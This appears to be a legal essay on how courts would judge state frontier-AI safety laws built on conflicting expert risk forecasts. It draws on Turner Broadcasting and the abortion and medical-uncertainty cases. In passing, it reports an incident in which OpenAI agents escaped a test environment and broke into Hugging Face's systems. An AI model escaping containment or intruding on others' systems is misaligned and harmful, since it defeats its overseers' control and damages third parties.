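# Conflicting Expert Forecasts of AI Risk as a Basis for Legislation

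## What a court must decide when AI experts disagree

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws meant to lower the chance that the most capable AI systems cause a disaster. The laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train those systems. No disaster on the scale the laws describe has happened, so the lawmakers had to rely on what researchers expect. In surveys, some researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe near zero and others put it high. If a developer sues, a judge with no training in AI has to decide whether a legislature may act on such conflicting forecasts.

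A judge can rule without deciding which experts are right, because the outcome depends more on which legal test applies. The test determines how much the state must prove and which side loses when neither can prove much.

### The laws that rest on predicted catastrophe

California acted first with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological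 or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on March 27, 2026, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which is similar to the other two laws but also requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier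 AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The most quoted forecasts are about human extinction, but the definition in SB 53 sets a much lower bar. A state defending the law needs support only for the claim that a model might contribute to an incident that kills 51 people or causes very expensive damage.

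### How an AI law reaches a court

American courts review a law only when someone it burdens sues, usually naming the official who would enforce it. *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) describes a typical case. On April 9, 2026, nearly three months before a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination was due to take effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general. It claimed that the law violated free speech, reached too far into other states' commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. Colorado has since replaced the law with a narrower one, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Trade groups sue in the same way. On November 13, 2026, before New York's law requiring warning labels on social media had taken effect, NetChoice, which represents Google and Meta among others, challenged it in court,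 according to The Straits Times' *New York sued over law requiring social media ‘warning label’*.

A company that sues this early usually brings a facial challenge, which asks the court to invalidate the law as a whole and not only its application to one party. It usually also asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends the law while the case continues. So the first ruling on the experts may come within months and without a trial, on the strength of written statements. (A developer can instead wait until the state seeks a penalty and raise the Constitution as a defense. By then the court would have some facts about how the law works in practice.)

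As of December 4, 2026, news coverage showed no First Amendment suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, though one may have been filed without being reported. The closest case is *xAI v. Bonta*, which challenges California's training-data disclosure law. It is on appeal, and a broad ruling could affect all three safety laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

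The state's main evidence in such a case is the legislative record, meaning the hearings, reports, findings and testimony that the legislature had before it when it passed the law. A challenger can attack a thin record, as xAI did when it complained that the Colorado law "lacks any statement of purpose or legislative findings" on the discrimination it prohibits (KUNC, *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*, 2026). California's lawmakers left a fuller record. SB 53 opens with sixteen findings, one of which cites hearing testimony and an expert report that the governor had commissioned.

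A full record can still hurt the side that made it. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote a background paper, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), for a May 2025 hearing. It describes the risks of frontier models as "for the moment, speculative and remote" and warns in the same sentence that the consequences "may be catastrophic or even existential." Lawyers challenging a law based on those risks would probably quote the first phrase, and lawyers defending it would probably quote the second.

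### Who has to prove what

Ordinary economic regulation faces rational-basis review, the most lenient constitutional test. The challenger carries the burden and has almost no chance of meeting it, because it must rule out every conceivable set of facts that could justify the law, while the state need not offer any evidence. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The justices conceded that the rule might be wasteful in many cases, but reasoned that the legislature might have thought people needed the prescription often enough to justify it. Under this test, a split among AI experts helps the state, because a danger that serious researchers believe in is at least conceivable.

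The government normally has to justify a law that burdens speech. Intermediate scrutiny applies when the burden is content-neutral, meaning the law limits speech for reasons unrelated to its message. The law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), New York City met that test with a rule requiring performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician. Protecting neighbors from noise was an important interest, and the rule did not depend on what performers sang. Restrictions on advertising and other commercial speech face a similar test, named after the *Central Hudson* case. As *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) summarizes it, the government's interest must be substantial, and the rule must directly advance that interest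 and go no further than necessary.

Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that regulate speech because of its content, which can include laws that tell a company what to talk about. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means, and laws rarely survive this test. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, used it to block a California law that made social media companies report on how they handle hate speech, misinformation and other controversial topics. Because the government bears the burden of proof, the challenger wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. The same is true when a court decides whether to block a law before trial, because each side bears the same burden then as it would at trial.

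Zauderer review, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the lenient exception for compelled speech. It covers laws that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. The disclosure must relate reasonably to a substantial government interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made clear that the state has to show this. The Ninth Circuit used the test in 2019 to uphold a city ordinance that made shops warn customers that a phone carried in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines.

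The word "uncontroversial" creates a particular problem for AI. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate. The warnings failed Zauderer because scientists disputed the danger. Disagreement among experts can therefore determine which test a court applies to a state's law.

### Speech or conduct

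A state would much rather defend a safety law under rational-basis review, which requires persuading the court that the law regulates what companies do and only incidentally what they say. SB 53 regulates both. Its ban on retaliating against whistleblowers looks like ordinary employment regulation, but it also requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and to summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Courts usually treat a requirement to publish information about a company's products as a regulation of speech. Some of this speech is also closer to opinion than to fact. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, such as a model's release date, but whether a model could help somebody build a weapon is a matter of judgment. Incident reports to the state's emergency office are a middle case, because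 they are compelled speech but regulated industries have long filed similar reports with little constitutional objection.

Limits on releasing a model are harder to classify. SB 53 does not ban any release outright, but it requires a large developer to follow its own framework. A company that has promised in its framework to hold back a dangerous model must do so, or change the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days. A law that forbade release until a model passed certain tests would raise the question of classification directly.

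Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that such a law would restrict speech. He compares a developer's choices of training data, training objectives and guardrails to a newspaper editor's choices. He adds that the public has a right to receive information, so a state that blocks a model also burdens the people who would read its output. But a model is a working tool as well as a source of text. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, the judge declined to dismiss the case on free speech grounds and wrote that the defendants had not explained why a language model's strings of words are speech. The case settled, so that view carries little authority. Barthold thinks it plainly wrong, but he acknowledges that Justice Amy Coney Barrett has also suggested that protection may depend on a human's expressive choice. An older case on encryption software, *Junger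 v. Daley* (2000), offers a possible compromise. A federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but that what the code can do matters when a court weighs the government's interest.

In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, Tone (2026) would protect most chatbot answers as courts protect the contents of a book. But he treats the harm as tangible, and a matter for ordinary tort law, in the case where OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This concession to the conduct side carries some weight because Tone writes for FIRE, a free speech organization.

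SB 53 is largely about cyberattacks and escapes of that kind, but that probably doesn't settle the matter in the state's favor. A law aimed at dangerous conduct can still work by making companies publish things, and the First Amendment question concerns the required publishing. The standard of review for those duties realistically seems to range from Zauderer up to strict scrutiny.

### Three disagreements that look like one

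Experts may disagree about present facts, such as whether current AI systems help people make biological weapons; about forecasts, such as whether future systems will; or about how much risk justifies a law.

It is a question of present fact whether a model on sale today can take an untrained person through steps that he could not manage with a search engine. Researchers can test this by giving one group the model and another group only the internet, then comparing how far each gets. They may argue about the result because the task is usually a harmless stand-in for the real one, but better tests would narrow the argument.

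Experts can only forecast whether that kind of help will contribute, in the next five years, to an attack that kills more than 50 people. The forecast depends partly on the test results and partly on things no laboratory can measure, such as how many people want to carry out an attack and how quickly safeguards improve. Experts can be badly wrong, but the question is still within their expertise, and the outcome will eventually be known.

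Even if the experts all agreed on a figure, say a chance of 1 in 1,000 each year, or about 2% over twenty years, they could still disagree about what the state should do. Two virologists who accept the same figure could differ on whether to make developers publish their safety plans, or whether to hold back for six months a model that would also speed up drug research. Those disagreements are not about virology, so neither virologist has a better claim to be right than a voter does.

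SB 53's findings contain all three kinds of statement. The California Legislature found that some developers' safety reporting is inconsistent, a present fact that a challenger could contest with documents. It found that interventions "should balance the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks," which is a value judgment. It also made a very cautiously worded forecast, that "there is concern that" advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks." Read literally, this is true as long as somebody is concerned, whether or not the concern proves correct. That would be enough for rational-basis review, but under a stricter test a judge would want to know whether the concern is well founded.

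Lawyers call a legislature's conclusion about what will happen with or without a law a predictive judgment. The leading case on how far courts defer to these judgments is *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, a dispute over cable television. Some legislation rests almost entirely on them. In 2024 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the target of SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor later vetoed, as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist." The Hugging Face attack has since shown that an AI agent can get out of its developer's test environment, but any claim about whether such an escape will ever kill 50 people is still a forecast.

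The standard of review determines who decides how much risk is too much, a question experts cannot settle. Rational-basis review leaves that decision almost entirely to the legislature. Under strict scrutiny, the judge asks whether the interest is compelling and whether a less restrictive law would have served it. Hardly anyone would deny that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, so the parties would probably dispute how real the danger is and whether publishing safety plans reduces it.

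Anyone judging such a law should therefore first identify the legal test that applies, because the same disagreement among experts can lead a court to uphold a law under one test and strike it down under another. They should next determine what each survey, signed statement or scientific assessment can prove under that test, and then consider attacks on the experts' credibility, such as the charge that AI companies exaggerate the risk of catastrophe to make their products sound powerful. They should judge the record as a whole last, because a law that rests partly on tested facts may survive even if a weak forecast is discredited.

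## Applying Turner: when a legislature may choose between conflicting forecasts

Turner is the most useful precedent for a state defending a disputed forecast. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations because it predicted that many stations would otherwise lose their audiences and decline or close. Economists disagreed about the prediction, and both sides had good figures. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld the law five to four without deciding which economists were right.

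### What Congress predicted and what the Court sent back

About 60 percent of American households had cable in 1992, and most of the rest relied on an antenna. Nearly every cable operator had a local monopoly. After three years of hearings, Congress concluded that operators had reason to drop local stations, because they competed with those stations for advertising and many had a stake in cable channels they would rather show. It predicted that a station dropped from cable would lose viewers, then advertisers, then the money to make programs, and that households without cable would have less to watch. So Congress passed "must-carry" rules, which required a system with more than 12 channels to set aside up to a third of them for local commercial stations that asked for a place.

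Cable companies sued soon afterward. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the rules faced intermediate scrutiny because they did not depend on what any station broadcast, but it did not yet uphold them. Four justices, in an opinion by Justice Anthony Kennedy, required the government to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law would relieve them in a direct and material way. Congress had written 21 findings into the statute, but the four thought the record behind them was inadequate.

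They wanted proof of two predictions. One was that cable systems would refuse to carry significant numbers of stations, and the other was that the refused stations would deteriorate badly or fail. They also wanted to know how much other programming the rules pushed aside. (Justice John Paul Stevens thought the existing record was good enough, but he voted to send the case back because otherwise no outcome would have had five votes.)

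Both sides then spent 18 months adding evidence to the record, which grew to tens of thousands of pages. It included Congress's hearings, new expert reports, sworn statements and internal documents from cable companies. A three-judge trial court upheld the rules two to one without holding a trial, and the cable companies appealed again.

### How the evidence conflicted

The government could point to what cable operators had done after courts struck down earlier must-carry rules in 1985 and 1987. In a 1988 survey sponsored by the Federal Communications Commission, 280 of the 912 stations that replied said cable systems had dropped or refused to carry them. Those 280 alone were about a fifth of all the stations in the country, and other affected stations may not have replied. Tom Meek, an expert for the law's defenders, argued that the survey had missed many cases. By his count, cable systems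 had dropped 1,261 stations for at least a year by the time Congress acted.

The problem also seemed to be growing. In 1989 the typical cable system left out about 11 percent of local stations. By 1992 the figure was between 19 and 31 percent, according to Stanley Besen, the cable companies' own expert. Meek used the same data to report that 47 percent of independent commercial stations were missing from the typical system.

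The cable companies also had strong figures suggesting that broadcast television was not in danger. While no must-carry rules were in force, 263 new stations had started broadcasting and only 31 had stopped, one of them after a tornado destroyed its transmitter. The average cable system was already voluntarily carrying the stations that accounted for about 97 percent of viewing in homes without cable.

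The economists also disagreed about whether cable companies had a motive to drop stations. Cable companies get most of their revenue from subscriptions, so dropping a station that people like to win some of its advertising looks like bad business. Roger Noll, an economist on the law's side, answered that apart from a few very popular stations, an operator's choice of what to carry had little effect on how many people subscribed.

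### The rule, and how the majority applied it

A judge in an AI case could directly apply the rule from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1997). The court asks whether the legislature "has drawn reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence." It does not reweigh the evidence or decide whether the legislature was right. If the evidence would reasonably support either of two conclusions, the legislature may choose between them. The government can win without a trial even if the evidence conflicts. The "substantial evidence" standard is also less demanding here than when courts review an administrative agency.

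Kennedy gave two reasons for this deference. Congress is better equipped than judges to collect and evaluate large amounts of data, particularly about fast-changing industries. It also holds the power to legislate, and a court that replaced Congress's predictions with its own would take over part of that power.

He then went through the unfavorable figures. The number of stations had kept growing, but the annual growth rate had fallen from 4.5 percent in 1986 to 1.7 percent by 1992. Broadcasters' advertising revenue had dropped 11 percent in real terms between 1986 and 1991, while cable's had nearly doubled. A recession might have caused some of this, but it was up to Congress to choose the better explanation. Few stations had gone bankrupt, but Congress could predict that a five-year downward trend would continue and act before the full harm occurred.

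The burden on the cable companies was small. The rules had gained broadcasters 5,880 channels, a little over 1 percent of roughly 500,000 nationwide. Of the country's 11,628 cable systems, 94.5 percent had not dropped any programming to make room, and the others had dropped an average of 1.22 services. The cable companies accepted these numbers but disputed their importance. They also conceded that operators would drop most of the added stations without the rules. The U.S. Supreme Court took this to mean that the 5,880 channels measured the law's benefit as well as its burden, and concluded that the law fit its purpose closely enough.

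Only four justices fully accepted the most disputed part of the government's case, the theory that cable companies would drop stations in order to weaken their competitors. Justice Stephen Breyer, who cast the U.S. Supreme Court's fifth vote to uphold the law, declined to rely on that theory. He thought it was enough that, without the law, cable systems would carry fewer local stations, whatever their motives, and people without cable would then have fewer and worse programs. If a legislature gives more than one reason for an AI law, a court that rejects one could likewise uphold the law on another.

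The majority also used evidence collected after Congress voted. Kennedy treated it as confirming that Congress had been reasonable, although his statement of the rule refers to the record before Congress. A state could probably offer newer AI studies for the same purpose, but passing a law on almost no evidence and hoping to find some later would be risky.

### Justice O'Connor's dissent

O'Connor (1997), in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, wrote for four justices who would have struck the rules down. She agreed that courts owe deference to Congress's predictions but argued that the majority had substituted deference for its own review. She wrote that judges have an "independent duty" to identify the interest behind a law that restricts speech, to test whether the findings are reasonable and to check that the law fits its purpose. Kennedy had said that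 the Court did not need to endorse Congress's economic theory. O'Connor answered that the theory was the whole justification for burdening speech, so upholding the law meant accepting the theory, whether or not the Court had examined it.

O'Connor's examination of the record weakens the case for the law. The figures on dropped stations were national totals, which did not show whether any town was short of television or whether anybody had watched the dropped stations. Of 504 local markets, 499 had at least as many commercial stations in 1992 as in 1987. The evidence of bankruptcies consisted of repeated references to the same 23 stations, which were apparently new. According to an expert on the law's side, advertising brought in only one to five percent of revenue at most large cable systems, which made the supposed motive for dropping stations look weak. Much of the testimony about motive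 came from broadcasters' trade groups and others who were now parties defending the law, and O'Connor thought judges should treat it with some skepticism.

She also doubted that the remedy worked. Meek had weighted each dropped station by the number of subscribers who lost it. About two-thirds of the losses he counted in mid-1992 remained two years later, when the rules had been in force for 19 months. If the rules did not reverse the decisions to drop those stations, she saw those decisions as poor evidence for the rules. She also called the majority's reasoning about the 5,880 channels circular, because any law looks well tailored if a court defines the problem as whatever the law changes.

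Kennedy replied that legislatures normally hear from the people a law will affect, that the cable industry had testified too, and that O'Connor was asking for more detail than courts can demand of lawmakers. His reply is fair on the witnesses but less convincing on the remedy, because Congress could have asked how many dropped stations the rules would restore. An AI developer's lawyers would probably criticize a safety law in the same way, arguing that its supporters had something to gain, that the evidence concerned models the law doesn't cover, and that publishing a document would not prevent the harm.

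### When a state can use the rule

Anyone relying on Turner should check three things before arguing about which experts are better.

1. The law has to be content-neutral. If a court decides that a duty to publish a safety framework regulates speech because of its content, strict scrutiny normally applies and Turner is of little use. The Supreme Court refused to apply it for that reason in *Brown*, a case about violent video games. A law that qualifies for Zauderer review has its own, more lenient test.

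2. There has to be real evidence on the side the legislature chose. Opposing evidence does not defeat the law, but a disagreement among experts is not evidence of danger either. The state needs something a reasonable legislator could rely on, such as test results, documented incidents or an expert report that explains its reasoning. The 1994 decision shows that long hearings and detailed findings may not be enough.

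3. The evidence has to connect the danger to what the law requires. In the cable case the connection was short, since the harm was losing a place on cable and the remedy was a place on cable. California's SB 53 needs more steps. Proof that a model could help someone attack a power grid does not show that making its developer publish a framework would make the attack less likely. The state would need separate evidence for that, perhaps that developers test more carefully when outsiders can compare their promises with their conduct.

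A court can still strike down a law that meets all three conditions if the law burdens too much speech. Massachusetts lost *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) for this reason. The state had kept most people 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics, and all nine justices found the law invalid. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny and faulted the state for not showing that it had seriously tried less restrictive measures. Kennedy's opinion in *Turner* was more lenient about alternatives, so a state would be unwise to rely on it alone.

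### Whether state legislatures get the same deference

The cable law was an act of Congress, and Kennedy wrote of the authority to make predictions "when enacting nationwide regulatory policy," which California can't do. A challenger could add that federal judges defer to Congress partly because it is an equal branch of the same government. The challenger could also argue that a state legislature with a small staff and a short session may not be much better than a court at evaluating machine learning research.

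The Supreme Court has not treated the difference as decisive. In *Los Angeles v. Alameda Books* (2002), a city had banned more than one adult business in the same building, relying on a 1977 study that linked concentrations of such businesses to crime. Justice O'Connor's lead opinion allowed the city to rely on the study, and cited *Turner* for the point that a city council is better placed than judges to gather and evaluate data on local problems. But under that opinion, if challengers cast doubt on a city's evidence or reasoning, the city must produce more evidence. AI catastrophe is also not a local problem that California's legislators understand better than anyone else.

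Federal appeals courts applied Turner's deference to states most openly in gun cases. In *Kachalsky v. County of Westchester* (2012), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, deferred to the state legislature's predictions when it upheld limits on carrying handguns. The Ninth Circuit did much the same in *Pena v. Lindley* (2018). It upheld California's requirement that new pistol models stamp identifying marks on the cartridges they fired, even though manufacturers insisted that the technology did not work well enough.

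In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court told lower courts to stop using this kind of balancing in gun cases. It based this rule on the Second Amendment and remarked that deference to legislatures is appropriate elsewhere. So the gun decisions no longer control gun law, but their assumption that a state's predictions deserve respect has survived fairly well. A state defending an AI law can expect some deference under intermediate scrutiny. The amount probably depends on whether its legislature studied the problem, since superior fact-finding is one of the two reasons courts defer.

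### Two recent cases on incomplete evidence

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) concerned a harm that the government had not shown had ever occurred. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market, partly because China might force the company to hand over data on TikTok's roughly 170 million American users. TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected, but argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The justices treated this as a disagreement about probability and left it to Congress. They quoted the 1994 Turner opinion, in which the Court accepted that lawmakers often have to forecast without complete empirical support, and upheld the law without dissent, even assuming that China had never used TikTok in this way.

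This is very helpful to a state with an AI law, but there are reasons for caution. The case concerned national security and a foreign adversary, where courts defer to Congress and the president more than usual, and the justices stressed that their holding was narrow. China had also spent years collecting data on Americans by other means, so Congress was predicting that it would use a new tool to keep doing so.

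*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) adds less about forecasting, but it concerned a state law. Texas required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three, applying intermediate scrutiny as worded in *Turner*. The websites argued that filtering software on children's devices would work better and that minors could still find the same material through search engines and social media. The majority did not require Texas to prove otherwise. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had joined O'Connor's 1997 dissent in *Turner*, wrote the majority opinion.

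The case shows that a state law can pass intermediate scrutiny even if the state has not measured in advance how well it will work. But nobody in the case denied that states may keep pornography from children. They disagreed about how states may do it, whereas experts on AI disagree about whether the danger exists.

### Extending a trend and predicting a first

When Congress predicted that cable systems would drop more stations, it had already watched them do so for years and had seen stations lose money and sometimes fail as a result. No AI system has caused the kind of disaster that SB 53 describes, so forecasters have no past rate to project forward. Their forecast depends on the assumptions that a model will be capable enough, that somebody will misuse it or it will escape control, that safeguards will fail, and that many people will die. O'Connor objected to untested premises even in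 a case with thousands of recorded incidents. Kennedy, in writing that Congress need not wait for the "entire harm," also assumed that part of the harm had already happened.

In *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), which upheld a state's limits on campaign contributions, the Supreme Court said that the amount of evidence a government needs depends on how novel and plausible its justification is. Missouri needed little evidence because the idea that large donations can corrupt politicians is old and easy to believe. Catastrophe caused by an AI system is a new justification, and many researchers find it implausible, so a legislature relying on it would probably need more evidence.

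The state's best reply is to break the forecast into parts, some of which people have already observed. Researchers can measure whether each new model gives more help with a cyberattack than the last one did. The Hugging Face attack was an escape of the kind SB 53 is meant to prevent, though on a smaller scale and without deaths. The state can then argue that it is extending a trend in capabilities and incidents, much as Congress extended a trend in dropped stations. It can also point out that if a past catastrophe were required, a legislature could act against the worst dangers only after they had killed people. It can cite TikTok to show that the Supreme Court does not insist on a past instance.

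This reply seems good enough for harm near SB 53's threshold. It gets weaker as the predicted harm becomes less like anything on record, and it gives little support to a claim about human extinction, but the state does not have to defend that claim.

The size of the burden would also matter. The cable companies lost only about 1 percent of their channels, which made it easier for the majority to tolerate doubt about the harm. A duty to publish a safety framework, which falls only on the largest developers, is arguably a similarly small burden. A state that kept a model off the market would need much more than an equally uncertain forecast, because it would have to explain why requiring publication, testing or reporting would not be enough.

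## Applying the medical-uncertainty cases, from Gonzales v. Carhart to Skrmetti

*Turner* dealt with a dispute among economists. The Supreme Court has an older line of cases about disputes among doctors, and a state defending an AI law will probably cite it because the rule sounds even more deferential to legislatures. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that legislatures have "wide discretion to pass legislation in areas where there is medical and scientific ..." The state would win most AI cases if that sentence were the whole rule, but courts have both upheld and struck down laws where medical opinion was divided, in one instance reaching opposite results on nearly the same evidence.

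### Vaccines, addiction and dangerous offenders

*Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) upheld a $5 fine against Henning Jacobson, who refused to get vaccinated when the Cambridge board of health ordered residents to do so during a smallpox outbreak. He offered to prove that vaccination did not reliably prevent smallpox and sometimes caused serious illness. The justices did not require a trial on those claims. They accepted that some doctors agreed with him, but reasoned that the legislature could act on the opposing view, which most doctors and most of the public held.

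*Marshall v. United States* (1974) concerned a federal law that offered some addicts treatment instead of prison but excluded anyone with two earlier felony convictions. Doctors knew little about which addicts would respond to treatment. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion and wrote that in areas of such uncertainty "legislative options must be especially broad."

Of these cases, *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) came closest to involving a forecast. Kansas wanted to keep a man who had repeatedly molested children confined after his prison term because it expected him to do it again. Psychiatrists disagreed about whether pedophilia is a mental illness, and the Court said that legislatures have the widest latitude where professionals disagree. Kansas still had to prove to a jury, beyond a reasonable doubt, that this particular man was dangerous.

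None of the three cases involved speech, and in none of them did the justices apply intermediate or strict scrutiny.

### Stenberg and Gonzales: opposite results on similar evidence

*Stenberg v. Carhart* (2000) concerned a Nebraska ban on intact dilation and evacuation, an uncommon method of second-trimester abortion in which a doctor removes the fetus largely whole. Doctors usually remove it in pieces. The ban had no exception for a woman's health. At the time, the Constitution protected abortion until a fetus could survive outside the womb, and earlier decisions had stopped states from pushing women toward riskier procedures.

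Doctors disagreed about whether the intact method was ever safer. A panel of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, the main professional body in the field, could think of no case in which the method was a woman's only option, but the college added that it might be the best option for a particular patient. Nebraska lost because of this disagreement. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for five justices, held that a ban needed a health exception if "substantial medical authority" supported the view that banning the method could endanger women. He reasoned that disagreement among doctors "signals the presence of risk, not its absence."

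Congress passed a national ban on the same method in 2003, again without a health exception, and doctors and clinics sued. Their witnesses testified that the intact method needs fewer passes with surgical instruments, which lowers the chance of tearing the cervix or piercing the uterus. They said it also takes less time, leaves less tissue behind and exposes the patient to fewer sharp bone fragments. The government's doctors replied that no scientific study had shown these advantages and that the usual method was always a safe alternative.

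Three federal trial judges examined this evidence closely. The judges in Nebraska and California concluded that the intact method was sometimes the safest. The judge in New York found many of the claimed benefits "theoretical or false," but struck the law down because the test under *Stenberg* was only whether a significant body of medical opinion supported them.

The Supreme Court reversed the rulings from Nebraska and California by five votes to four. Kennedy accepted that both sides had medical support and held that this uncertainty was enough to save the law in a facial challenge. The Court's membership had changed since *Stenberg*, in which Kennedy had dissented. Justice Samuel Alito had replaced Justice O'Connor, who had voted to strike down Nebraska's law. New evidence does not explain the different result, since a federal appeals court had found the records in the two cases "similar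 in all significant respects." Congress had defined the banned method more narrowly than Nebraska had, but that did not settle whether the law needed a health exception.

Kennedy's legal reason was that *Stenberg*, as lower courts had read it, left legislatures no margin for error, because part of the medical profession could defeat a regulation simply by disagreeing with it. He also pointed to facts that made a legislative mistake less harmful. Experts on both sides agreed that the usual method was safe, and a doctor who needed the intact method could probably avoid the ban by first giving an injection that ended the fetus's life. A woman with a particular medical condition could also bring a narrower suit, where a court could measure the risk more accurately.

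### The findings Congress got wrong

The government had asked for a broader ruling that would uphold the ban based solely on Congress's findings. Kennedy refused, writing that although the Supreme Court reviews Congress's findings deferentially, it has an "independent constitutional duty to review factual findings" when constitutional rights are at stake.

Justice Anthony Kennedy gave two examples of why the Court had to review Congress's factual findings for itself. Congress had found that no medical school taught the intact method, but testimony showed that several did. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent named nine, including Columbia and Yale. Congress had also found a medical consensus that the method was never necessary, but the trial evidence contradicted this. Ginsburg criticized how Congress had reached its conclusions more harshly, pointing out that nine professional associations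 had told it the method had real safety advantages. According to the California trial judge, none of the six doctors who testified before Congress had ever performed it.

The government won despite these errors. Kennedy set aside the claimed consensus, found genuine disagreement, and held that the disagreement was sufficient to uphold the law. If the government had needed to prove that the method was never necessary, it would probably have lost because of these errors.

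Courts' independent duty to review legislative findings applies to AI laws at least as strongly, because free speech is one of the rights at stake. A legislature should therefore not write that experts agree AI threatens a catastrophe. A developer could disprove that with a few sworn statements from experts who disagree, and a judge who sees that one finding is false may trust the others less. SB 53's finding that "there is concern" about catastrophic risk is much weaker, but it could not be disproved this way.

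### When Texas had to show a benefit

A 2013 Texas law tested the limits of *Gonzales*. It required every doctor who performed abortions to hold admitting privileges (permission to admit and treat patients) at a hospital within 30 miles, and every abortion clinic to meet the building and staffing standards of a surgical center. The state said both rules protected women's health. A federal appeals court upheld almost all of the law, reasoning that legislatures, not courts, must resolve medical uncertainty.

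In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning by five votes to three. Breyer, writing for the majority, quoted Kennedy's passage on the independent duty and held that judges must weigh a law's actual benefits against the obstacles it creates. Texas had written no findings into the statute, which made it easier for him to rely on the evidence from the trial.

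That evidence strongly favored the clinics. In the studies before the court, fewer than 1 in 400 first-trimester abortions led to major complications. A clinic in El Paso had performed more than 17,000 abortions in ten years without sending one patient to a hospital in an emergency. Its good record made privileges harder to get, because hospitals often grant them only to doctors who admit a minimum number of patients. At oral argument, Texas's lawyer conceded that the record contained no example of a woman the privileges rule would have helped. The evidence for the surgical-center rule was also weak. Texas let midwives deliver babies at home, although childbirth is about 14 times as likely as abortion to kill the patient.

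The burdens were easy to measure. Texas had about 40 clinics before the privileges rule and about 20 after, and the surgical-center rule would have left seven or eight. The number of women of childbearing age living more than 200 miles from a clinic rose from roughly 10,000 to 290,000. Texas called its own experts, but the trial judge gave them little weight after learning that a consultant for the state had controlled much of the content of their reports.

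In *Whole Woman's Health*, the state claimed medical uncertainty and lost. The justices asked what the rules had achieved, and did not accept that the medicine was uncertain merely because each side had hired doctors.

### How Dobbs and Skrmetti restored deference

That approach lost its majority within four years. *June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020) concerned a Louisiana admitting-privileges rule almost identical to the Texas one. The trial judge had found that it would leave the state with one or at most two clinics and do nothing for women's health. The Court struck down the law 5–4, but only because Chief Justice John Roberts felt bound by the Texas decision, which he still thought wrong. He declined to weigh benefits against burdens and repeated the line from *Gonzales* about wide discretion. But he accepted the trial judge's findings about how many doctors and clinics would have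 to stop providing abortions, so a careful trial record was decisive even for a judge who disliked the test.

*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) removed the test. The Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion and made abortion laws subject to rational-basis review. It accepted reducing fetal pain as one of the interests supporting Mississippi's 15-week ban. Doctors dispute whether a fetus can feel pain at that stage, but the majority did not need to settle the question.

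In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same leniency outside abortion. Tennessee had barred doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to help them transition, while allowing the same drugs for other conditions. A trial judge applied intermediate scrutiny, found the state's evidence of danger too weak, and blocked most of the law. Six justices upheld the law under rational-basis review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Skrmetti*, they reasoned that the law drew lines by age and medical use, and not by sex in a way that called for closer review.

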